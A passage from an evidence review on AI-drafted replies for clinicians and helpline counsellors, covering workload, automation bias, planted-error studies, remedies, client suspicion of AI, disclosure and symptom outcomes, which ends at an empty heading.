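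This idea is reasonable and fits some other evidence. In a live study covered by Hu and colleagues, 72% of clinicians surveyed believed that drafts could reduce their mental load, but only 41% believed they could reduce inbox time. A 2025 statement by American kidney specialists, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, describes a similar gap for AI scribes, which turn recorded visits into notes. The scribes ease the mental burden but save only a few minutes per day.

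If drafts caused the relief at Stanford, clinicians who used them more should have felt more relief, and the published figures allow a rough test of this. In the table, "doctors" includes advanced practice practitioners, such as nurse practitioners. The figures for drafts and reply time cover everyone in each group, but the task load figures cover only the 73 people who completed both surveys.

| Group | People surveyed | Drafts used per person in five weeks | Change in reply time (seconds) | Fall in task load (points) |
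|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors | 30 | 9.9 | +9 | 8 |
| Primary care nurses | 5 | 5.0 | −28 | 11 |
| Primary care pharmacists | 7 | 5.1 | +54 | 22 |
| Gastroenterology doctors | 21 | 1.1 | +20 | 16 |
| Gastroenterology nurses | 10 | 45.0 | −9 | 21 |

The gastroenterology doctors' task load fell by 16 points, but something other than the drafts must have caused most of that drop, because the doctors used only about one draft each in five weeks. Even if the 21 who answered the surveys had used all the drafts the group of 58 used, that would be only about three each. Reading drafts without using them can't explain much either, because the average doctor in the group answered only 13 messages that came with a draft.

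Garcia and colleagues mention that the tool's novelty, or people's awareness of being studied, may explain the change between the surveys. People may also have been hopeful that help was on its way. The second survey followed a pilot in July and August, when work may have been calmer. Without a control group, it is impossible to tell these explanations apart.

The pharmacists' results are weak evidence that work can feel easier while taking longer. They used 44% of the drafts available to them, the highest rate of any group, and reported the largest fall in task load, although each reply took them 54 seconds longer. But there were only seven pharmacists, and each used only about five drafts in five weeks, which could hardly have changed their work much.

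The idea is more plausible for the gastroenterology nurses, who used 45 drafts each. Their task load fell by 21 points, about five points more than it did for the doctors in their department, who had hardly used the tool. If we treat the doctors as a rough control group, the drafts account for perhaps five points of the nurses' drop. With only ten nurses and 21 doctors, that difference could also be due to chance.

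Clinicians' sense of the time they saved is also unreliable. Of the 13 survey comments about time at Stanford, 12 were positive, although the logs showed no saving. Clinicians also rated the tool's ability to save time almost the same before and after the pilot, so they may have been reporting what they had expected. The self-reported gains on the Indian helpline may be unreliable too.

Some of the relief could still be real, but it may depend on how people edit. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some drafts directly and revised others by telling the software what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than editing directly but introduced errors. Some of the apparent relief may therefore come from paying less attention to the exact words the patient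 will read.

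## What happens when clinicians rely on suggestions too much?

Paying less attention to a draft can do harm only when the draft is bad. Two habits can then lead clinicians to leave its faults in the reply they send. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer or text one sees, even after thinking it over.

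Suppose the woman who looks after her mother writes: "I asked about respite care again. Mostly I think everyone would manage better without me." The AI's draft offers sympathy and three ways to find respite care. A therapist with automation bias skims the draft and sends it. An anchored therapist reads it properly, softens the opening and corrects the name of a local charity, but her reply is still about respite care. If she had written the reply from scratch, she might have asked what the client meant by saying everyone would manage better without her.

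van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, divides the errors of automation bias into commission, where a psychologist follows wrong advice, and omission, where she fails to act because the software did not prompt her. The respite draft leads to an omission. It is hard to catch because every sentence in it is correct. *Beyond Time Saved* draws a similar contrast for AI-written clinical notes, which tend to fail by leaving things out or quietly rearranging them. A wrong alert is at least a single claim that a clinician can accept or reject.

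### Doctors and planted errors

In a simulation published in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* both summarise the study. Twenty American primary care doctors reviewed AI drafts for 18 patient messages and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies, one by overlooking signs of a possible blood clot and the other by treating a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

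At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and the average doctor missed two thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits.

These figures also show that editing a draft is poor evidence that a doctor checked it for errors. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error, but no more than nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited it and left the error in.

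Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 95% found them helpful, while 75% considered them safe and 70% accurate. So at least four doctors trusted the drafts without agreeing that they were accurate. Perhaps they trusted themselves to fix any errors, as many therapists do when they try similar tools, but the doctors in this test mostly failed to fix them.

The study had no group of doctors who wrote without drafts, so it can't show how many of the misses the drafts caused. Some doctors might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug even without a draft. The patients were also fictitious, and doctors may read more carefully when the child is real. In the live hospital pilots that Guo and colleagues reviewed, clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used. That looks less like over-reliance, but it isn't very reassuring, given the four doctors who edited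 a draft and left the error in.

Biro and colleagues suspect that seeing mostly good drafts made the doctors less attentive to errors in the bad ones. If so, doctors will catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves, but patients could still be safer. In the simulation, 22% of drafts were faulty and doctors missed two thirds of the errors, so about 15 replies per 100 were bad. If a better model made errors in 2% of drafts and doctors missed 90% of those errors, fewer than two replies per 100 would be bad.

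Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, then wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong much more often than those of real systems, so the experiment shows that experts are susceptible but doesn't measure how often they go wrong at work. In another experiment Sánchez describes, wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. A bad draft from a respected supervisor might therefore mislead a therapist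 as easily as one from AI.

### How drafts changed replies to cancer patients

An older study provides better evidence of anchoring than the Biro simulation because its doctors also wrote replies without a draft. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, used GPT-4 to write 100 fictional questions from cancer patients and draft a reply to each. An oncologist checked that the questions were realistic. Six radiation oncologists then answered 26 messages each in their usual way, and in a second stage edited drafts until they were fit to send.

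In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the doctors judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were medically correct but were wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey the urgency.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. Longer replies may well be better, since a busy doctor who writes 34 words probably leaves out things that would help the patient. The content is more worrying, because the drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell the patient to come in or to say what the doctor would do next, though they offered more education and self-care advice. When Chen and colleagues sorted the content into ten categories, the edited drafts resembled the unedited ones and differed clearly from what doctors wrote alone.

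Doctors also agreed with each other more when they had a draft. Agreement on the clinical content of their replies rose from 0.10 without drafts to 0.52 with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. That seems likely, since better wording alone should not lead two doctors who disagree about the urgency of a symptom to agree. But part of the rise may come from both doctors keeping the same paragraph of harmless advice. More agreement is also welcome if the drafts are right.

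This study is dated because it tested a 2023 model. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, two hospital-managed systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39 out of 5 for quality. But that comparison did not establish that the drafts were safe. A reviewer who likes a draft may have missed an error or omission in it, as most of the doctors in the Biro simulation did.

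### Suicide risk and advice given too soon

None of these experiments involved therapists or counsellors. The nearest evidence comes from the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, where counsellors used none of the 11 unusable suggestions. That is encouraging, but with so few cases, the true rate of using bad suggestions could still be as high as 24%. The counsellors also had to retype suggestions, which gave them time to notice a poor fit.

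Misjudging urgency, the main fault in the cancer drafts, is also a risk in mental health care. Clients often hint at suicide instead of naming it, and a draft that answers the practical part of a message but misses the hint looks complete. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to verify, so clinicians seem most likely to over-rely on drafts with omissions like this.

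Advice given too soon is a milder fault that probably gets through more often. Many counsellors on the Indian helpline complained about it in drafts, so they can recognise it, at least when they have time. But a researcher could not easily plant it as an error, because a breathing exercise that is premature for one client is welcome to another. The harm is also hard to see, because a client who feels hurried may just write less or stop writing, and nobody will trace that to a draft.

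The helpline's counsellors disagreed about how useful the copilot was in high-risk cases. In the survey by Pham and colleagues, 67.9% agreed that it helped them ensure clients' physical safety. In response to an open question, 19.6% named suicidal thoughts or self-injury as the cases where the tool helped most, while 14.3% named them as the cases where it helped least. Critics said that editing caused delays, that the tool gave limited help in detecting suicidal thoughts, and that its "ladder-up" responses (probably the questions that move step by step from thoughts of suicide to plans and means) were less accurate for severe cases.

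| Counselling experience | People surveyed | Agreed the tool helps ensure clients' safety | Agreed it improved their skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 20 | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| 6–12 months | 13 | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| 1–3 years | 16 | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| Over 3 years | 7 | 85.7% | 57.1% |

Only 9 of the 20 newest counsellors agreed that the tool helps with safety, compared with 29 of the other 36. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance in a single comparison, but it is the widest of many in the survey, which makes chance a more plausible explanation. Agreement does not rise steadily with experience after the first six months, and the 85.7% figure represents six people out of seven.

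Pham and colleagues link the split to how people work. One counsellor with more than three years' experience, who often has three clients at once, valued the copilot's suggestions for extra safety checks. A newcomer who takes one client at a time preferred to concentrate on the person and write the reply alone. An experienced counsellor may also get more out of a draft because she knows what a risk assessment should contain, so she can use the draft as a checklist and tell whether it is complete, which a newcomer can't do.

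Beginners in the survey trusted the software least on safety, but the survey recorded only opinions, so it doesn't rule out the common fear that beginners will defer to the software. The inexperienced radiologists did worst when the suggestions were wrong, and a new counsellor who doubts the copilot may still miss what a particular draft leaves out. To find out, the helpline would have to show new and experienced counsellors the same drafts, including some that miss a sign of risk, and count how many of these omissions each group caught.

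### Do counsellors gain or lose skill?

Counsellors who rely on drafts every day might also get worse at writing replies on their own. In the helpline survey, 69.6% agreed that the copilot had improved their counselling skills and 7.1% disagreed. In the interviews, 55% raised concerns about losing skill.

The coders also marked 85% of interviewees as describing an improvement in skill, so at least eight of the 20 must have talked about both gains and losses. The two are compatible, because a counsellor can learn good phrases from the drafts while losing practice at finding her own. One interviewee worried about being unprepared "when I need to shift to calls", where no draft would appear.

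Neither figure measures skill, because a counsellor who writes better replies with the copilot can feel more skilled even if she would write no better without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, who were not clinicians, on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help, but afterwards they did worse on their own and gave up more easily. The tasks were short, however, and a counsellor who meets hundreds of clients may learn from the drafts in a way that someone solving a few problems does not.

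The evidence on clinicians comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The Polish study that Sánchez reviews covered 19 experienced endoscopists at centres that had introduced AI detection. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The drop could reflect lost vigilance, but the study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain it.

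A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no such decline. It ran for three years at one centre, with AI in half of the endoscopy units, and analysed 4,712 patients. In procedures without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept their higher detection rate, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. Working in the units without AI may have kept the doctors in practice. If so, regular work without the tool could protect skill, and a helpline could easily arrange that. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

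Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from replying to someone in distress. Van Zyl fears that psychologists will lose diagnostic skill and that trainees will never fully acquire it, but bases the argument largely on medicine and on studies of the general public.

A helpline could measure the copilot's effect on skill by giving it to a random half of its new recruits from the first day and to the other half after six months. At the start and end of those six months, everyone would answer the same simulated clients without the tool, including one by phone, and assessors who did not know who had used the copilot would score the replies. About 64 people per group would be enough to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which is the gap between an average counsellor and one at about the 69th percentile. Repeating the final test with the copilot switched on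 would separate what counsellors had learned from what the tool adds.

### Remedies and what they cost

A remedy for over-reliance can easily cause under-reliance. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for the model alone. The trial did not establish why access helped so little, but the doctors evidently failed to benefit from much good advice. A general warning that AI makes mistakes could make this worse.

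Training does not seem to be enough to prevent overreliance. In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to Sánchez. Those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped at all.

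Evidence is mixed on whether explaining AI suggestions reduces over-reliance on them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians spot and correct errors. Explanations also take time to read, which in live chat could easily use up the time saved by the draft.

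#### Flags

Flagging doubtful advice is the remedy with the best direct evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases to 72 doctors trained in AI. Each case came with ChatGPT's recommendations, and three of the six sets contained serious planted errors. The treatment group also saw a note about ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with an accuracy score for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

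The trial can't separate the effect of the note from that of the traffic light, and its main result is a score for reasoning, not time. Glancing at a light takes a second or two, but waiting for three more models to run could take longer, and a red light should send the clinician back to the conversation. Software can also rate a diagnosis more easily than whether a reply suits a frightened client.

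A service could instead flag signs of suicide risk in the client's message, whatever the draft reply contains. But a clinician might take the absence of a flag as reassurance. In a small study of breast screening that Sánchez reviews, readers found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when they could see that it had marked nothing.

Suppose a therapist working alone would notice 71% of hints about suicide. With software that flags hints, she responds to every flag but notices only 39% of the hints it misses. If the software flags a share s of all hints, she catches s + 0.39 × (1 − s), which exceeds 0.71 only when s is above about 0.52. She would therefore catch slightly fewer hints than she would alone if the software flagged half of them, but about 94% if it flagged 90%. She would spend perhaps a minute rereading after each false alarm.

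#### Partial suggestions and writing first

Pham and colleagues suggest offering parts of a reply, such as an empathetic sentence or a safety flag, so that the counsellor stays involved. They say it is unclear whether this would save as much time as complete drafts. In the experiment on phone emails described earlier, sentence-by-sentence help saved only about a fifth as much. That experiment did not test whether people caught more errors. They might, because someone who assembles a reply from parts has to decide what it is about. But a suggested sentence can also be wrong, and a short one is easy to accept.

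Writing her own reply before seeing the AI's draft should protect a therapist against anchoring, because she has already decided what matters. She could then check the draft for anything she missed. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a study of prescribing in which wrong automated advice led clinicians to abandon a correct first judgement in only about 5% of cases. This suggests that a judgement already made is fairly robust, although prescribing is a very different task. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial, tested ways for clinicians and AI to work together on diagnoses. But comparing two replies takes longer than comparing two diagnoses, because the clinician has to read both replies.

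Requiring therapists to write their own reply before seeing the AI's draft would certainly take more time. If a therapist takes 90 seconds to write a reply and 25 to read the draft, she needs at least 115 seconds per message, compared with 90 without the tool. A service that wants to save time could hardly require this for every message. If it did so only for the one message in 20 that raises a concern about risk, the added time would average little more than a second per message. The service would also need some way to enforce the rule, because a hurried therapist could type "Hi" to reveal the draft.

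#### Planted tests and limits on use

A service could occasionally show clinicians a deliberately faulty draft and tell them afterwards whether they caught it. Researchers have used planted errors to measure over-reliance, but the studies above do not show that regular tests reduce it. The software would have to block the faulty draft if the clinician tried to send it, and even then the interruption could delay a reply to a client in crisis. Running the tests with simulated clients would be safer.

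The tests could take little time. With one test in every 50 drafts and 30 seconds per test, the average is 0.6 seconds per draft. But the results would be a poor measure of any one person's performance. A counsellor who reviewed 872 drafts, the average number of copilot messages on the Indian helpline over seven months, would have taken about 17 tests. If she caught 12, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 87%. The tests would be more useful for finding which kinds of error everyone misses.

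Pham and colleagues also propose limiting how many drafts a counsellor can request per conversation, or allowing drafts only in certain phases, but they tested neither limit. A cap would be hardest on overloaded counsellors, who are among those who value the tool most. Switching drafts off once a client mentions suicide would not slow counsellors much if such messages are rare, and some counsellors already prefer to write those replies themselves. But it would remove the extra safety checks that the experienced counsellor valued, and it would not help a client who has hinted at suicide without anyone noticing.

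## Do clients receive better care?

In studies that hid who wrote each reply, mental health clinicians have rated AI-written replies about as highly as human ones. But these ratings measure only clinicians' opinions of the replies, and far fewer studies have followed clients to find out whether the replies help them.

### Blinded ratings

*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) came closest to an online therapist's daily work. The researchers wrote five messages from invented clients on an online course for functional somatic disorder, in which people have lasting physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Four psychologists who had worked on the course shared the answering and took a median of 18 minutes per reply. An AI model answered the same messages using the same summary of the course, and the researchers kept its first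 attempt at each. Fifty-four clinicians, two thirds of them psychologists and the rest doctors, rated the ten replies from 1 to 5.

| Quality rated | AI replies | Psychologists' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| Professionalism | 4.25 | 4.11 |
| Fit with the course | 4.13 | 4.13 |

Only the difference in empathy was statistically significant, and it was less than a quarter of a point. The averages are fairly precise for these ten replies, but five AI replies are too few to judge how the model would respond to other clients, no matter how many people rate them.

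Thirty of the clinicians also wrote comments, which were more critical than the scores. They found the AI replies polished but generic, sometimes too sympathetic, and not challenging enough. Suppose a client writes that she cancelled a walk because her back hurt, and the draft praises her for listening to her body. A rater could reasonably give that praise full marks for empathy, even if it works against a course meant to help her become active again. The comments may exaggerate the problem, since people tend to comment when they have a complaint.

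The test was not quite fair to either side. The AI wrote in English, but a translator put the psychologists' replies into English from Danish, so they may have lost some of their tone. The psychologists also had none of the background a therapist normally has about a client. But the model was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and a current one would probably write better replies. The researchers did not assess safety separately, and no clients took part.

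AI did better in earlier comparisons. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) had 43 clinicians rate answers to six letters from readers of a Swedish newspaper. GPT-4 wrote some of the answers and the newspaper's experts wrote the others. The clinicians rated the AI answers higher on two of three kinds of empathy, and their ratings of scientific quality did not differ significantly. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from an online forum where therapists answer the public. The study's 150 members of the public and 23 therapists generally rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama above those from the forum's therapists.

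Neither study used a demanding human comparison. A newspaper expert writes for thousands of readers, and a typical answer runs to more than 800 words. A therapist on a public forum may not put much effort into answering a stranger. A therapist writing to her own client can refer to what they discussed last week, which none of these writers could do.

About three quarters of the members of the public in the forum study said they would still prefer a human therapist. This is compatible with their ratings, because they may want clear writing and also a person who remembers them and is responsible for what happens next. In principle, a therapist who uses suggested replies could offer both.

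*Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian study, compared AI replies with what therapists said in 154 publicly available sessions of motivational interviewing, which helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. GPT-4o mini wrote the next line at each of 3,706 points where the therapist spoke. Its lines had little in common with the therapists' (an average similarity of 0.29, where 1 is identical), but scoring software, the only rater, gave them 0.72 out of 1 for how well they suited the conversation.

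The therapists more often clarified a detail, asked a direct follow-up question or ended the session, while the AI kept reflecting the client's feelings. The AI's scores also fell by about 0.0005 per turn as sessions went on, but over an average session of 24 therapist turns the total drop was only around 0.01, which hardly matters. Venkat Bhat, one of the researchers, said in *Testing AI Therapy Responses Before They Reach Patients* (George and Gane, 2026) that "sounds supportive" is not the same as "safe and effective therapy".

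All of these studies tested text that no clinician had reviewed for a real client. A therapist might cut the excess sympathy from a draft or, like most of the doctors in the planted-error test, miss its faults, so a good draft doesn't guarantee that the client receives a good reply.

### Replies written with AI help

The best-known experiment on people writing with AI help is the trial of HAILEY, which suggests edits to peer supporters' replies. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) recruited 300 peer supporters from TalkLife, an online platform where people, mostly untrained, answer each other's posts. If a supporter typed "Don't worry!" to someone under stress at work, HAILEY might suggest "It must be a real struggle!" instead. After a short lesson on empathy, each supporter answered ten posts, either with or without HAILEY.

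Replies written with HAILEY averaged 1.77 for empathy on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.48 for unaided replies. That is 19.6% higher, but a small difference on this scale. Software assigned these scores, and a tool designed to add expressions of empathy should do well on a measure of such expressions. Other TalkLife users provided a better test by comparing replies from the two groups, and the HAILEY replies had a real but modest advantage. The users found them more empathic 46.9% of the time, the unaided replies more empathic 37.4% of the time, and the two equally empathic in the remaining cases.

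Supporters who said they found it hard to write replies gained 39%, compared with 12% for the others. With HAILEY, the two groups scored almost the same, at 1.74 and 1.79, so the tool seems to have brought weaker writers up to the level of stronger ones. However, the researchers asked about difficulty only after the task, and using HAILEY could have changed the answers. The comparison by experience avoids this problem because participants reported their experience beforehand. Supporters new to online peer support similarly gained more than the others, 34% compared with 13%. Trained clinicians would probably gain even less.

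Some supporters with access to HAILEY never consulted it, and their replies scored 1.13. Sharma and colleagues suggest that they could have benefited from it. But these supporters scored well below the average for the group without access (1.48), so many of them may have put less effort into the task.

As in the Washington test of ranked replies, no real client received these messages. Sharma and colleagues also left out posts about suicide and self-harm. The trial measured only empathy, and the Indian helpline's counsellors removed empathy from drafts more often than they added it.

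The Indian helpline's copilot may have improved counselling more broadly. Pham and colleagues write that earlier work there found better quality on 23 measures when counsellors used it. They give no reference for this, and do not list the measures or the size of the gains. Who did the scoring would matter a great deal. The copilot follows the helpline's training guidelines, so if the measures check whether messages follow those guidelines, its drafts would score well almost by design. Until the details are available, the claim is weak evidence that the copilot improves quality, though it is a reason to investigate.

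### When clients suspect AI

Some clients on the Indian helpline asked whether they were talking to an AI even before its counsellors had AI help. Shah and colleagues used a language model to search 75,777 of these earlier conversations, from June 2024 to March 2025, and found that clients suspected AI in 1,157 (1.5%). The share rose from 0.8% in the first month to 2.6% in the last.

The most likely reason for the rise in suspicions is that more people had used a chatbot and had begun to wonder whether anyone who answered them in writing was human. Some clients may also have been reacting to the helpline's automated greetings, since nearly 40% of the suspicions arose in the first quarter of the conversation. The last month's figure could be too high if the data included a few conversations that used the copilot, which launched on 8 March.

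If the data are clean, all of these clients were wrong. In the survey by Pham and colleagues, nine of the 56 counsellors mentioned that clients had asked whether they were AI, and in the interviews, counsellors described using the copilot less after this happened. Yet at a rate of 1.5%, a counsellor who never uses the copilot has a 78% chance of meeting at least one suspicious client in 100 conversations. A client's question is therefore poor evidence that the client noticed an AI draft. Neither paper reports how often clients are suspicious when counsellors do use drafts, so it is unclear whether drafts make suspicion more common.

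Shah and colleagues also used the language model to identify what might have triggered each suspicion. The most common triggers were questions that the counsellor had not answered directly (17.9%), repetitive replies (14.6%), impersonal replies (12.5%) and slow replies (8.5%). These are plausible, but the paper does not report how often they also occurred when clients were not suspicious. If counsellors fail to answer a question directly in 18% of all conversations, those unanswered questions may have nothing to do with the suspicion.

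Counsellors interviewed by Pham and colleagues instead thought that instant replies, perfect grammar and formal phrasing made clients suspicious. The clinicians in the Danish study relied on similar clues, often taking uneven or informal writing as a sign of a human author. A copilot might reduce suspicion by shortening a long wait or picking up a question the counsellor had missed, but increase it by adding polish and repetition.

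When a client asked whether they were talking to an AI, 84% of counsellors offered reassurance, such as "I assure you; this is not ai!" Of the clients who were reassured, 55% then seemed less suspicious and another 28% moved on. The other counsellors steered the conversation back to the client's problem without answering, and only 48% of their clients moved on. The rest pressed the point, grew frustrated or left. Shah and colleagues conclude that reassurance works much better than avoidance. It probably does, although counsellors may have avoided the question more often with clients who were already angry.

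The reassurance was also true, but "This is not AI" would be misleading at best from a counsellor who has just sent a generated draft. The client may want to know whether a person is there, whether that person has read the messages, and whether she wrote the replies herself. A counsellor who uses drafts carefully can truthfully say yes to the first two. She might write, "I'm a person and I've read everything you've sent. I sometimes use software to help me word my replies." The helpline study did not test an answer like this, so it is unclear whether it would calm clients as well as a flat denial does.

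A false denial may work better in the moment, but it makes matters much worse if the client discovers it. Some of the 1,157 suspicious clients asked the counsellor not to lie, and 250 said they wanted a human. Only two said they preferred AI. However, most expressed no clear preference, and the 250 account for only about one in 300 of all conversations.

### Telling clients about AI

A service could avoid this problem by telling clients from the start that its clinicians use AI, but clients may then value the replies less. The Swedish newspaper study appears to support this concern, at least for clinicians. The clinicians in the study read each answer and then guessed who had written it.

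| Average rating (1 to 5) | AI wrote it | Expert wrote it | Rater guessed AI | Rater guessed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Sharing the person's feelings | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |
| Understanding the person's view | 3.67 | 3.39 | 2.91 | 4.19 |
| Wanting to help | 3.66 | 3.27 | 2.83 | 4.13 |

Clinicians gave far higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written, whoever the real author was. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards experts. But the causation could run the other way, because a clinician who finds an answer warm and sensible may conclude that a person wrote it. Clinicians guessed the source correctly only 45% of the time, so they must have based their guesses on something else, very plausibly the quality of the answer.

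Experiments that assign labels at random avoid this problem. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people identical medical advice labelled as coming from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI. This is discouraging because the third label is the closest to a suggested reply. However, the participants were judging an invented exchange, not messages from a clinician they knew. Hlynsson and colleagues describe another experiment, on everyday mental health problems, in which naming the source raised people's ratings of human answers but hardly changed their ratings of AI answers. This suggests that clients may be giving extra credit to a person who took the trouble to write, more than penalising AI.

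#### A label that lasted nine weeks

Hlynsson and colleagues also tested labels on people in treatment. In their trial of an online course for social anxiety, clients received written feedback about once a week, either from a human therapist or from an AI whose drafts a psychologist checked. The researchers told some clients in each group that a human had written the feedback and others that an AI had. They therefore misled half of the clients about the source, but every client knew when signing up that this might happen.

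Before the course began, clients expected treatment with human feedback to be more credible. But what the researchers told them had no detectable effect on their symptoms or on their alliance with the therapist (the bond between them and their agreement about the work). A belief that lowers someone's rating of a single message may matter less after they have spent weeks on a course and found the feedback useful.

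Each of the four groups had only about 44 people, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. People who strongly object to AI may also have avoided a trial that advertised it. Still, few clients in the trial seemed troubled about who had really written their feedback. When the researchers offered to tell them at the end, only about 20% wanted to know.

#### Finding out by accident

Clients have reacted much worse when they felt deceived. In January 2023, Rob Morris of the peer support service Koko announced that about 4,000 people had received messages written with AI help and had rated them higher than messages people wrote alone. Koko soon withdrew the feature. Morris said it stopped working once people learned a machine had helped, because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty". He gave no figures for this change, so the announcement is better evidence of how Koko saw the problem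 than of how many users minded.

The announcement also drew heavy criticism over whether users had properly consented. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, describes similar tests on other peer support platforms and notes that many go ahead with little public scrutiny.

Two years later, some therapists' clients had the same experience. *Therapists are secretly using ChatGPT* (Clarke, 2025) describes a woman who wrote to her therapist about the death of her dog. The reply was kind, but the therapist had left the chatbot's introduction at the top, offering a more human and heartfelt version. A client who sees this learns that her therapist used AI, hid it, and may not have read the message before sending it. Any of the three could damage trust, so such cases are weak evidence about how clients would react if their therapists told them about the AI at the start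 of therapy.

They do show that secrecy is risky for the therapist as well as the client. The woman might have accepted a plainer note in her therapist's own words, or even an AI draft if she had known about it. After an accident like this, she may doubt every earlier message, including those the therapist wrote herself.

### Do clients' symptoms improve?

The Swedish social anxiety trial also provides the best evidence on symptoms. It compared 88 clients who received AI-written feedback with 88 who received human feedback. The AI messages were suggested replies, because a psychologist could have changed or rejected each one.

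The two groups did not differ significantly on a social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68. Clients with AI feedback seem to have ended up about one point worse, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. Hlynsson and colleagues had decided to accept a disadvantage of up to 3.3 points. Since the interval extends beyond that, they could not show that AI feedback was as good as human feedback.

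This does not mean AI feedback was worse. The trial stopped early, with 263 participants instead of the planned 480. Even if the two kinds of feedback were equally good, a trial with an interval this wide would have had only about a 28% chance of showing that AI feedback was good enough. To raise that chance to 80%, the researchers would have needed around 740 clients in the groups with feedback, not 176.

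The similar results may also be due more to the course than to the quality of the AI messages. Everyone in these groups worked through the same nine modules, and people who took the course in any form improved far more than those on the waiting list, by roughly 13 or 14 points. That comparison includes 44 people who received no feedback. If feedback adds only a little to a good course, who writes it can't change the outcome much. In messaging therapy, where the messages are the treatment, who writes them could matter more. Also, ten of the 13 human therapists were students in the last term of their clinical training, so the study compared the AI mostly with beginners.

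Harms reported by clients did not differ between AI and human feedback. This is reassuring about common harms, but the trial could easily have missed rare ones. If AI messages seriously harmed one client in 100, there would be a 41% chance that none of the 88 clients was affected. The trial also excluded people at significant risk of suicide, for whom a missed hint would be most dangerous.

Whether AI feedback is good enough depends partly on what clients would get without it. Someone who would otherwise spend nine weeks on a waiting list would still get most of the course's benefit even with a loss of 5.9 points. But a service could give that person the course without feedback, which takes no therapist time, so being better than waiting is not enough to justify AI drafts. They are worth having if they help clients more than the course alone does or make clients more likely to finish it.

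No published trial appears to have tested how suggested replies affect clients' symptoms in messaging therapy, email counselling or helpline chat. Pham and colleagues did not measure client outcomes. In the Dutch helpline trial, Salmi and colleagues measured the counsellors' confidence. The helpline already asks people to rate their chats, so the researchers might also have learned something about clients with little extra effort.

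#### More engagement, similar symptoms

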